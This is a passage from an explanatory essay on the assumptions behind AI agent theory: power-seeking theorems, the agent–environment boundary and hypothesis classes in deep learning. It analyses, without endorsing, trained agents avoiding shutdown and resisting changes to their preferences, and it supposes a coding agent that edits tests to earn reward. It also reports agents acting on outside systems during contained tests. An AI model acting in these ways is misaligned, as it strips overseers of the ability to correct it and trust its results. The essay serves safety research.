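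Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. This is plausible, since developers want methods that can produce agents for many tasks. But the theorem still counts shuffled settings equally, and developers do not choose settings by shuffling. A highly retargetable method would also let a developer produce an agent that accepts being switched off, if the developer could specify a reward for this and the agent generalized as intended. The danger arises when either condition fails, and the theorem does not estimate how often that happens.

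### Goals that fit the training rewards

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training more directly. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal that fits the rewards the agent received in training, and they assume that the agent ends up with one of these goals. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent choosing between shutting down and avoiding shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid it.

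This is an improvement because it no longer treats all reward functions as candidates. Suppose training includes states 1 to 100 and its rewards determine how much the agent values each of them. The agent then enters a building it has never seen, where it can switch off or go on to any of ten new rooms. Training has not determined the value of the rooms or of being off in that building, so goals that assign the same values to the first 100 states can favor different actions there. If the undetermined values were independent draws from one distribution, as in the earlier example, going on to one of the rooms would be better than switching off under ten goals in eleven.

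The argument still depends on the agent having a goal at all. It also needs a probability for each goal in the set, because it makes a claim about what is likely. If 1,000 goals fit the training rewards and 900 of them would lead the agent to avoid shutdown, the chance of avoidance is 90% when training is equally likely to produce each goal. The chance could be close to zero if training strongly favours a simple goal such as following the operator's instructions, or close to 100% if it strongly favours one of the 900. Which goal training favours depends on the network's inductive bias and can't be determined by counting the compatible goals.

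Developers can also change the situation to which the theorem applies. If they include many kinds of shutdown in training and reward compliance, goals that resist those kinds are no longer compatible with training. The argument then applies only to shutdowns that differ from all the training examples. There may be few of these for a chatbot, but there are probably many for an agent that acts freely on the internet.

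Experiments on preferences suggest that training does not select goals evenly. Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI system and compared the ratings with the models' fitted utilities. Larger models generally had preferences against outcomes that gave them power through physical force, though some capable models were an exception. The models' preference for other kinds of power was moderate and did not change with scale. Acceptance of changes to their future preferences fell with scale, which is closer to what the theorems suggest.

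These are answers to hypothetical questions, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that such answers predict actions. A more direct test would be to train many small networks in an environment like the one with four end states, using each of the 24 rankings as the reward for some of the networks, and then give each network a new opportunity to avoid shutdown. If the networks followed the rankings, the training process would be retargetable in that environment. Their choices about shutdown would then show how training weights the compatible goals in networks of that size and kind.

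## A fixed boundary between agent and environment

Someone who switches an agent off or edits its program acts on the agent itself, not on the world around it. AIXI's formula has no place for such an event, because a Cartesian boundary separates the agent from its environment. The boundary combines three assumptions:

- *Fixed channels*: the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards.
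- *A protected policy*: nothing in the environment can change the rule by which the agent picks its actions, although the actions themselves may depend on what it observes.
- *Outcomes as a function of the action*: for every available action, there is a definite answer to what would follow if the agent took it, or at least a definite probability for each outcome.

A chess program meets all three conditions. Its only output is a move, no position on the board changes its code, and the rules determine the new position after every legal move. A party guest considering a third glass of wine does not have a protected policy, because drinking it would affect how she decides about a fourth.

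The assumption about outcomes is hard to drop when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world, even though this assumption looks the most harmless.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show how self-knowledge can interfere with a trivial decision.

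A natural way to evaluate an action is to ask how probable each outcome is, given that the agent takes that action. But a perfect reasoner that knows its own program also knows what it will do. If it knows that it will take the \$5, then

$$P(\text{gets \$10}\mid\text{takes \$10})=\frac{P(\text{takes \$10 and gets \$10})}{P(\text{takes \$10})}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

The value of the better action is undefined, so the agent has no reason to switch to it. AIXI avoids this problem because its actions are inputs to the programs it considers. It can run each program on any sequence of actions, including ones it will never take, and its formula doesn't require probabilities for the actions themselves.

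An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the \$5, even though each bill is worth exactly what is printed on it.

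The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If one can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then one can prove $P$. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$. The agent finds it and takes the \$5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
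3. The agent does not take the \$10, so the second half of $P$ is also true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.
4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and steps 1 to 3 prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of $P$. The agent finds it and takes the \$5.

The agent takes the \$5 because it has proved, by valid steps, that taking the \$10 would earn nothing. That statement is true only because the agent takes the \$5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. More thinking does not correct the mistake, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the \$10.

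The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the \$10 only by default. A more realistic test would use an agent that accepts the first proof it finds about the value of both actions and takes the better action according to that proof. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the \$10, since a very short proof shows what each bill is worth. But in a world whose behaviour is harder to work out, the genuine proof is longer while the spurious proof is almost the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

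Adding some uncertainty removes the division by zero but does not make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path leads to \$5 and the right path to \$10, but a damaged agent loses whatever it picks up. Since the agent goes right only when damaged, its expected gain given that it goes right is \$0, so it goes left. The conditional probabilities are correct, but this is a bad reason to go left, because an undamaged agent would have gained \$10 by going right.

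The agent could instead act at random from time to time and learn from the results. This works only if it cannot predict when it will do so, because otherwise it can treat those occasions as a special case and conclude nothing from them about ordinary ones. Even then, a rare random act may have different consequences from a habit. Suppose an employer can read an agent's program before hiring it as a security guard. The employer may still hire an agent that steals at random once in 10,000 nights, but will not hire one that steals whenever it profits. The first agent would wrongly learn from its random thefts that a habit of stealing is profitable.

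People easily take the \$10, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect machines to fail at it. They think the problem shows that nobody can yet say what a reasoner inside the world does when it considers an action it will not take. The right answer is obvious from outside because whoever describes the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine a different agent in the same place.

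### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct way to remove the boundary from AIXI is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI* in their work on embeddedness failures. Researchers commonly assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth could find no solid proof of this, so the two investigated the question.

Joint AIXI treats the whole history, actions included, as a single sequence that some unknown program prints. Let $M$ be Solomonoff's distribution, $h$ the history so far, $a$ the agent's next action and $e$ the *percept* that follows, meaning the observation together with the reward. Joint AIXI predicts the percept by

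$$M(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{M(h\,a\,e)}{M(h\,a)}$$

and plans to maximize reward under these predictions. The denominator is never zero, because $M$ gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Joint AIXI can therefore evaluate any action, however unlikely it is to take it.

The agent's own actions now count as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs of equal weight remain. In one, the agent presses a button at 90% of steps and the button pays \$1. In the other, it presses at 10% of steps and the button pays nothing. If joint AIXI considers pressing, the press itself favours the program that predicted it, so the probability of payment is

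$$\frac{0.5\cdot0.9}{0.5\cdot0.9+0.5\cdot0.1}=0.9.$$

AIXI would put it at 0.5, because it treats its actions as inputs that carry no information. Joint AIXI thus follows a form of evidential decision theory, although Wyeth and Hutter note that it is short-sighted in that it predicts the next percept without considering the actions it intends to take later.

Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a maximization that is harder to compute than any program it considers, so realizability fails for the history as a whole. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about such actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They then asked whether joint AIXI would still learn to predict its percepts.

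Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept copies it. This follows from a theorem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. For some choices of the other bits, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that each repeated bit will match.

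The cause is that the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to less than 1. This happens because some programs print a few symbols and then halt or run forever without printing another. The remainder is the probability that the sequence has ended.

An adversary can make this gap very large. Pick a number $n$, say 30, and build a string by watching lower bounds on $M$ rise. Whenever the bound for adding some bit passes $2^{-30}$, add the opposite bit. Each addition gives up at least $2^{-30}$ of probability, so the additions must come to an end, and from then on each possible next bit has a probability of at most $2^{-30}$. But the string itself has a short description, because the whole procedure depends only on $n$. Encoding the number 30 takes about ten bits, so apart from constant factors the string has a probability of at least $2^{-10}$. After it, the chance of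 any further bit is at most about

$$\frac{2\cdot2^{-30}}{2^{-10}}=2^{-19},$$

or one in 500,000. The predictor is almost certain that the sequence is over.

The adversary joins many such strings, built with larger and larger $n$, to form the list of actions. Infinitely often, right after an action, joint AIXI gives a substantial probability to the history stopping there, so the probability it gives to the correct percept drops below some fixed level under 1. If that level were 0.9, a hundred such drops would bring the total probability of the correct percepts below $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and further drops would push it towards zero. Under the mixture that AIXI uses, this total probability stays above a fixed positive level because the program "copy the action" keeps its prior weight.

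This failure is mild. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the correct bit always retains at least some fixed probability, and the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible by comparison. Joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to receiving no percept, but it does not come to expect the wrong one.

The remedy is to *normalize* the predictor by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. If the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.399, the normalized probability of the correct bit is $0.6/0.601$, or about 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor eventually predicts every computable pattern in part of a sequence, whatever the rest contains. In outline, a program that prints a wrong bit breaks the pattern at a definite position. Because the pattern is computable, another program can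 detect the break and stop there. The pattern-breaking programs therefore amount to descriptions of finite strings, whose share of the total weight approaches zero as the sequence grows.

For joint AIXI, this means the normalized version learns to predict every deterministic computable environment under any sequence of actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The result was unexpected because Lattimore and colleagues knew of no other theorem about Solomonoff's predictor that depends on normalization.

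The theorem does not cover environments with randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that it does extend for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle. That proof also gives a rate, which the earlier theorem lacks. If describing the pattern takes $K$ bits, the expected number of times the forecast is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

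$$\frac{(K+C)\ln2}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the pattern. For $K=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 3,500 if one ignores $C$. For the ordinary predictor, the random case remains open.

Nobody knows how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. It may never produce the peculiar sequences on which it fails to learn, so the negative result may not matter in practice. The positive result covers only the agent's predictions. The common belief that AIXI cannot work without its boundary is therefore neither proved nor refuted. Wyeth and Hutter have shown only that one simple way of removing the boundary makes learning fail in the worst case, and that a small change restores much of the agent's ability to learn.

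### A boundary inside the Game of Life

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but its computation still has no specified place in the environment. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start with an environment that contains no agent and work out when a part of it counts as one.

Their main example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every tick, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The grid is *universal*, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation, and *local*, meaning that a cell's next state depends only on the current states of the cell and its neighbours.

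An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells that works as an automaton. Some cells hold its internal state $\theta$, others its input $x$, and others its output $y$. In each cycle the automaton computes

$$y=\pi(x,\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x,\theta),$$

where $\theta'$ is its next internal state. In the terms of machine learning, $\pi$ is the policy and $u$ the learning rule.

A cycle may take several ticks, and the more ticks it takes, the more outside cells can affect the internal state. If the internal state fills a square of 100 by 100 cells, only the 404 cells in the ring around it can affect it within one tick, but the 4,400 cells in a ring ten cells thick can affect it within ten. Lewandowski and colleagues require the input to include every outside cell that can affect the internal state during a cycle. The input $x$ and the internal state $\theta$ then determine the next internal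 state $\theta'$, whatever the rest of the grid contains.

They prove that under this condition the automaton faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only part of that state. The usual interaction loop thus reappears without a boundary added from outside, in a world where agent and environment consist of the same cells and follow the same rule.

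The derived boundary is weaker than AIXI's. Everything that reaches the internal cells counts as input, including a stray pattern that wrecks them, and the update rule $u$ maps such an input to a broken internal state. The condition guarantees fixed channels, but it does not protect the policy in any sense a designer would care about. The condition also only partly restores outcomes as a function of the action. An outside observer can set the output cells to any value and run the rules forward, but the automaton cannot do this to itself. Its output already follows from $x$ and $\theta$, so it could still face the five-and-ten problem.

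Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that such an agent always has finite capacity. A patch of ten cells has 1,024 possible states, so with constant input it must repeat itself within 1,024 cycles and cannot count to 2,000. A larger patch can count further, but the grid around it is unlimited, so no agent here can outgrow its environment and hold a full model of it, although many theories assume that an agent can. An automaton on the grid also takes up a minimum amount of space, so it cannot observe details much smaller than its own parts. One cycle may take many ticks, so it cannot keep up with the fastest events around it.

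They argue that such an agent should never stop learning, and they propose an objective that rewards this, *interactivity*, which measures how much easier an agent's future behaviour is to describe for someone who knows its past. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its behaviour is already simple to describe, and one that acts at random scores low because knowing its past does not help describe its future. In their experiments, deep networks with the usual nonlinear units could not sustain interactivity, while linear ones did and improved as they grew. An agent that stops learning scores badly almost by definition, so the result does not show that agents with other goals must keep learning, although they face the same capacity limit.

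### An agent that the environment computes

Thirteen years earlier, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had removed the boundary more radically, and they did so in two stages.

A *space-embedded* agent keeps its program and memory in the environment. At each step it proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. This embedding alone means that no agent can do well in every environment. An environment can identify an agent by reading its program, so for any agent there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent 1.

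A *space-time-embedded* agent also relies on the environment to run its program, so it gets only as much computing time as its surroundings provide. Orseau and Ring write $\pi_t$ for the bits that make up the agent at step $t$ and define its value by

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. The only choice left is the initial program $\pi_1$, which must fit within a given number of bits. The best agent is the one whose initial program has the highest value.

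For example, utility might be 1 as long as a certain pattern in the Game of Life, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it, so a good initial program may have to build defences or learn to dodge. The agent may also drift away from the cells where it began, and Orseau and Ring accept that after the first step the boundary between it and its surroundings may become unclear or disappear.

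This approach solves the five-and-ten problem by comparing programs instead of actions. A designer who can install either a program that takes the \$5 or one that takes the \$10 installs the second. Each program's value depends only on actions that program will take, so calculating it never requires dividing by zero. But the designer now makes the decision. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that only the process that writes the initial program has genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

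Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside, whereas an embedded agent has to work out how to think from within. In effect, the definition moves the boundary from the agent to its designer. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The formula implies almost nothing about what the best program would do until someone supplies a more specific $\rho$, which describes the universe, and Orseau and Ring concede that they know very little about it.

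A program that reasons about its own future versions may put off an important task forever. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who studied such programs in a model based on formal logic where some simple approaches lead to this problem. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will have the same goal and make sure that someone presses the button, so it can safely wait. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday's version, and no version ever presses the button. Orseau and Ring's definition would give such a program a low value, but it does not show how to write a better one.

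### Where the boundary holds in language-model systems

In a language model, the boundary fits best around a single *forward pass*, the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The parameters are fixed during the pass, so no text can change them. The surrounding program then adds whichever token the system picks to the text. All three assumptions hold about as well as they do for a chess program.

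Over a whole conversation, the network resembles joint AIXI more than AIXI. Pretraining fits one distribution to entire documents, so the network learns to predict both sides of a dialogue, and its own earlier words become evidence about what comes next. If it has made two careless errors in a program, a third may become more likely, because people who make two often make more. The failure that Wyeth and Hutter found cannot occur, because a language model's next-token probabilities always sum to 1. Their positive result does not apply to the network either, because it concerns a predictor that weighs every program.

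Claims about safety, however, usually concern an agent that works for hours, keeps notes and uses tools, rather than a single forward pass. Whether the boundary holds for this agent depends on what counts as part of it. If the agent is the network alone, a file with its standing instructions belongs to the environment, and editing the file is an ordinary action. If the agent is the network together with its scaffold, the same edit changes the agent's policy. Both descriptions are accurate, but a theorem that assumes a protected policy applies only to the network alone, while users mostly care about the network with its scaffold.

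Training can break the boundary even for the network alone, because a model's outputs can enter its successors' training data and change their policy, a path that is not among the model's official channels. Suppose 1% of human texts on some subject repeat a false claim, and each model repeats the claim twice as often as its training texts do. A model trained only on human text then makes the claim 2% of the time. If 30% of each later training set comes from the previous model and the rest from humans, the claim appears in $0.7\cdot1\%+0.3\cdot2\%=1.3\%$ of the next set, so the next model makes it 2.6% of the time. Over further generations the figure approaches 3.5%, whereas an analysis that treats the policy as fixed would keep it at 2%.

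An agent can influence its own training more directly when its tools reach whatever produces the reward. AIXI can represent a world in which some action raises its reward by tampering with the source, so tampering alone is compatible with the boundary. But in a network under training, the reward also changes the parameters. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. Its attempts to write a correct program succeed 40% of the time, but editing the test file always works. Training will then tend to make editing more common, and each edit helps shape the policy that chooses the next action. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems during tests meant to be contained, so developers do not always build the boundary they intend.

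Copies of a model also make the boundary between agent and environment unclear. Demski and Garrabrant note that when the environment contains a copy of the agent, it is unclear whether the agent controls one body or two. Suppose one copy writes code and another reviews it, and the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes that other programmers make. If the reviewer were an ordinary part of the environment, 10 of every 100 mistakes by the writer would get through. But if half of the writer's mistakes come from misconceptions that both copies share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 5 of the other 50, so 55 get through. If both copies run on the same parameters, retraining the writer would also change the reviewer.

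A boundary that is rarely breached can't be treated as approximately fixed, because the chance of a breach grows with each interaction. If an agent makes 200 tool calls per task, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering its standing instructions, the chance of at least one alteration is about 2% in one task and 86% over a hundred tasks. After the first alteration, the agent follows a different policy, so results about the original policy no longer apply.

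Developers can influence how closely a system fits this idealization more directly than they can for the others, because they decide what a tool can reach. They can run the grader on a machine the agent can't access, make the agent's instructions read-only, and label model-written text so they can exclude it from later training. The screening condition of Lewandowski and colleagues suggests checking that everything that can change the parameters, the instructions or the reward passes through a listed channel. Such a list covers only the paths its makers thought of, so they also need tests in which a capable agent looks for the ones they missed.

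## Known hypothesis classes

Theorems about learning agents usually start from a list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight. Nobody can write such a list for a large trained network, although developers can list the channels through which an agent's instructions or parameters might change, even if they miss some.

This assumption differs from realizability, which holds if the truth is in the learner's class. A hypothesis class is *known* if the person applying a theorem can state what the class contains and how the learner weights it. Either condition can hold without the other:

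| | Class and prior known | Class or prior unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the class | A Bayesian who considers every bias from 0 to 1 predicts a coin with a constant bias. | A network learns to add three-digit numbers. Some setting of its parameters adds correctly, but nobody can list the other rules it might have learned. |
| Truth outside the class | The newcomer has three explanations for her late buses, and the real cause is a level crossing. | A language model looks after a company's servers. |

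The newcomer is wrong, but anyone who has seen her three hypotheses can predict her mistakes. She will never blame the level crossing, and she will keep relying on Mondays or the rain. Nobody can predict the language model's mistakes in this way.

### Theorems that take the class as an input

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves that a Bayesian learner's excess log loss is at most $\ln(1/w(h))$ for every countable class and every choice of weights, so calculating a number from the bound requires specifying both the class and the weights. If $w(h)=2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the bound is about 693,000 nats. That is useless for a sequence of 10,000 bits, because a predictor that gives every bit a probability of 50% loses only about 6,900 nats on it.

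The input to Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandit learner likewise determines its hypothesis class, and the regret bound covers only hypotheses in that class.

To train a network, a developer chooses an architecture, data, a loss and an optimizer. Nobody knows how to turn these choices into a weighted list of hypotheses, except in small cases such as the coin experiments, where researchers can compare the network with exact Bayesian predictors.

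### Why the architecture does not settle the matter

An architecture determines a *nominal class*, the set of functions the network can compute under some setting of its parameters. For a small enough network, knowing this class may be enough.

Suppose a network reads three bits and outputs 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are $2^8=256$ functions. The training data includes the correct output for every input except 111. The output is 1 for 011, 101 and 110, and 0 for the other four. Two of the 256 functions fit these seven examples: "at least two bits are 1", which outputs 1 on 111, and "exactly two bits are 1", which outputs 0.

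A single artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. It can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three binary inputs, including "at least two" but not "exactly two". If it outputs 0 for 000, its threshold cannot be negative. If it also outputs 1 whenever exactly two inputs are 1, every pair of weights adds up to more than the threshold, and so do all three weights together. The architecture therefore forces it to output 1 for 111.

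With enough neurons in a hidden layer, a network can compute all 256 functions, so its nominal class no longer determines its answer on the eighth input. The seven examples rule out 254 functions and leave two, which disagree on that input. A learner with equal prior weights on all 256 would give each of the two a probability of 1/2, so it would learn nothing about the eighth answer from the seven examples. If the network reliably gives one answer, its inductive bias must favour that answer.

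Larger problems leave far more functions that fit the data. There are about 1.07 billion inputs of 30 bits, so a million labelled examples leave more than a billion inputs undetermined, and each undetermined input doubles the number of functions that fit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about deployed systems in *Learning Theory*, a part of its research agenda: inductive biases, rather than the training loss, govern how a model acts on unfamiliar inputs. These biases come from the architecture, the optimizer, the order of the training data, the way text is split into tokens and several other choices.

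### The random-label experiment

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the nominal hypothesis class of a practical network explains little. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. They gave every training photograph a random label, so a frog might be labeled "truck", and then trained standard image networks on these photographs.

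A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned random labels for all 50,000 training photographs. It labelled about 10% of new photographs correctly, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fit all its training data, but it labelled about 86% of new photographs correctly. Adding two standard methods against overfitting raised this figure only to about 89%, so most of the useful bias came from elsewhere. A larger network learned about 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories.

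Classical learning theory often bounds the gap between training and test accuracy using only the hypothesis class and the number of examples. With random labels, this gap was 90 percentage points, so any valid bound of this type must be at least 90 points, even though the gap with true labels was only 14.

Later researchers accepted the result but disagreed about how surprising it was. Also in 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize noise, so the order of learning is part of the bias. In 2018, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that kernel machines, an older and better understood method, can also fit random labels and still predict well when trained on true labels. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that established theory already covers such cases. He held that a learner can have a very large hypothesis class as long as it has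 a soft preference for simple members.

One result that supports Wilson's view gives weight to functions with short descriptions. Fix a code before seeing the data. With a probability of at least 99%, every function that the code describes in $K$ bits satisfies

$$\text{test error}-\text{training error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+\ln100}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training examples. If someone can compress a trained network to 5,000 bits without changing its outputs, then with $n=50{,}000$ the gap is at most 19 percentage points. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed this far, since the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits. The limit is then 107 points, which promises nothing. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds of this kind for heavily compressed language models.

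This bound holds even though nobody knows the network's inductive bias, because the code does not have to match that bias. But the bound covers only new examples from the source that produced the training data. If the input 111 never comes from that source, "at least two" and "exactly two" both have a test error of zero, and the bound holds for both.

### Deep learning as a search over programs

Some researchers think the unknown bias resembles Solomonoff's prior. On this hypothesis, gradient descent searches a space that contains nearly every efficient program and favours simple programs built from reusable parts. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff's theory has gained new attention as a possible part of the explanation for deep learning.

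In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied small networks with seven input bits and random parameters. They found that some functions appeared very often, and that these tended to be simple. There are $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits, so if all were equally likely, the same function would almost never appear twice. Chris Mingard and colleagues later found, on small image and text problems, that among the functions that fit the data, training tends to reach those that random parameters would produce most often.

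In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number as angles and combined the angles with trigonometric identities, rather than storing a table of answers.

The hypothesis predicts that a network will prefer the simpler of two functions that fit its data, and researchers can test this on small networks. Applying it to a new case requires knowing which function is simpler, and that depends on the language used to describe them. A single neuron can compute whether at least two inputs are on, but not whether exactly two are, so "at least two" is simpler in a language whose basic operation is a neuron. "Exactly two" is simpler if the basic operation is checking for an exact count. Nobody has identified the right language for a large transformer.

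The hypothesis also doesn't explain how training searches for programs. Gradient descent fails on hidden-subset parity even though the correct program is very short, so training does not always find a short program when one exists. Defenders can restrict the claim to programs that training can build piece by piece, with each piece lowering the loss. The restricted claim seems plausible, but no one has yet made it precise enough to predict, before training, what a language model will do on an unfamiliar request.

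### Why a universal prior would not help

Sterkenburg argues that no prior is universal in the sense that would make the details of networks' bias unimportant if networks approximated it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both conditions, because every computable predictor, including a trained network, fails on an adversarial sequence that some other program can print.

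One reply is that a universal method only needs to do about as well as any method people could use. The log-loss bound implies that a Bayesian mixture of all computable predictors meets this weaker standard, but the mixture is not computable, so people could not use it.

Machine learning has a similar result, known as "no free lunch". Averaged over all 256 functions from three bits to one bit, every learner that has seen the outputs for seven of the eight possible inputs predicts the last output correctly exactly half the time. A learner does better than chance only if it favours some functions and those functions tend to occur in the world.

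The choice of universal machine matters here as well. Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to translate programs from one machine's language into another's and back. The predictors based on the two machines then never differ by more than 1,000 bits of total log loss. That difference is negligible over a billion observations, but it is large enough to allow different predictions for the single input 111, because either of the descriptions "at least two" and "exactly two" may be shorter by only a few bits. A claim that networks behave like Solomonoff's predictor up to a constant is therefore compatible with either answer.

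### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes a learner's bias by how much of its parameter space leads to each solution. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and one model computes $wx$ from its input $x$ while another computes $w^2x$. The squared error is proportional to $w^2$ in the first model and to $w^4$ in the second. If the permitted error is 0.0001, $w$ has to be within 0.01 of zero in the first model but only within 0.1 in the second, a range ten times as wide.

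In general, the volume of parameter settings with error below $\varepsilon$ scales roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$ for small $\varepsilon$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, which is 1/2 for $wx$ and 1/4 for $w^2x$. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many different settings compute the same function.

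For a Bayesian with a prior over parameters, Watanabe's theory gives the probability of a region of parameter space after $n$ examples. Leaving out smaller terms, it is proportional to $e^{-F}$, with

$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss of the best setting in the region. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 nats lower than a rough one, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. The Bayesian favours the rough solution until $0.001\,n=10\ln n$, which happens at about 117,000 examples, and then switches to the accurate one. The theory thus predicts sudden changes in what a learner has learned as data accumulate.

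Researchers know exact learning coefficients for linear networks, and Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a method to estimate them in other trained networks. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of small transformers into stages in which the networks learned different skills. AISI lists it as an open question whether these estimates can predict changes in a model's capability or honesty.

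The theory describes a Bayesian learner, but gradient descent follows one path through parameter space instead of sampling from a posterior. The theory also usually assumes independent examples from a fixed source, whereas in reinforcement learning the data change as the policy improves. A learning coefficient measures how complex a solution is but not what it does on a new input, so "at least two" and "exactly two" could have the same coefficient.

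### Five lines of work on a theory of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) gather five lines of research that they believe are growing into a "mechanics" of learning, comparable to the branches of mechanics in physics. The table gives typical predictions of each line and their limits.

| Line of work | What it predicts | For which networks | What it leaves out |
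|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | The whole course of training | Linear networks and kernel methods | Most of what nonlinear networks learn |
| Simplifying limits | How training behaves as width or depth grows without limit | Very wide or very deep networks | How far a given network is from the limit |
| Empirical laws | Average loss, from the size of the network and its data | Many kinds, including large language models | What a model with that loss does in a particular case |
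| Study of training settings | Which learning rate and other settings suit a larger network | Families of networks that differ mainly in width | Which of several well-fitting functions the network learns |
| Universal behaviour | Similar biases and representations in different networks | Various image and language models | Rare inputs on which the networks differ |

A linear network shows what a full solution looks like. Suppose the network multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, $a$ and $b$, and the correct multiplier is $s$. If $a$ and $b$ start out small and equal, gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared error makes their product $u=ab$ grow according to

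$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

If the network learns two independent patterns in this way, one with strength $s=3$ and one with $s=1$, both from $u=0.001$, then at time $t=2$ it has learned 98% of the stronger pattern and 5% of the weaker. If training stops there, the network behaves almost as if the weaker pattern did not exist, although its nominal class contains the exact solution. In this case, theorists can calculate the inductive bias from the training procedure.

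They cannot yet do this for a language model. An empirical law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats per token for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. But two models with the same loss could respond differently to a request to delete a backup.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory that describes coarse statistics of training and predicts average behaviour accurately, but doesn't rigorously bound the worst case. Such a theory would miss a harmful action on one input in 10,000. They also expect it to break down in many small or specially constructed cases. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than secrecy, since researchers can record every parameter and inspect every training example. Much of the complexity comes from the data, which nobody has found a simple way to describe.

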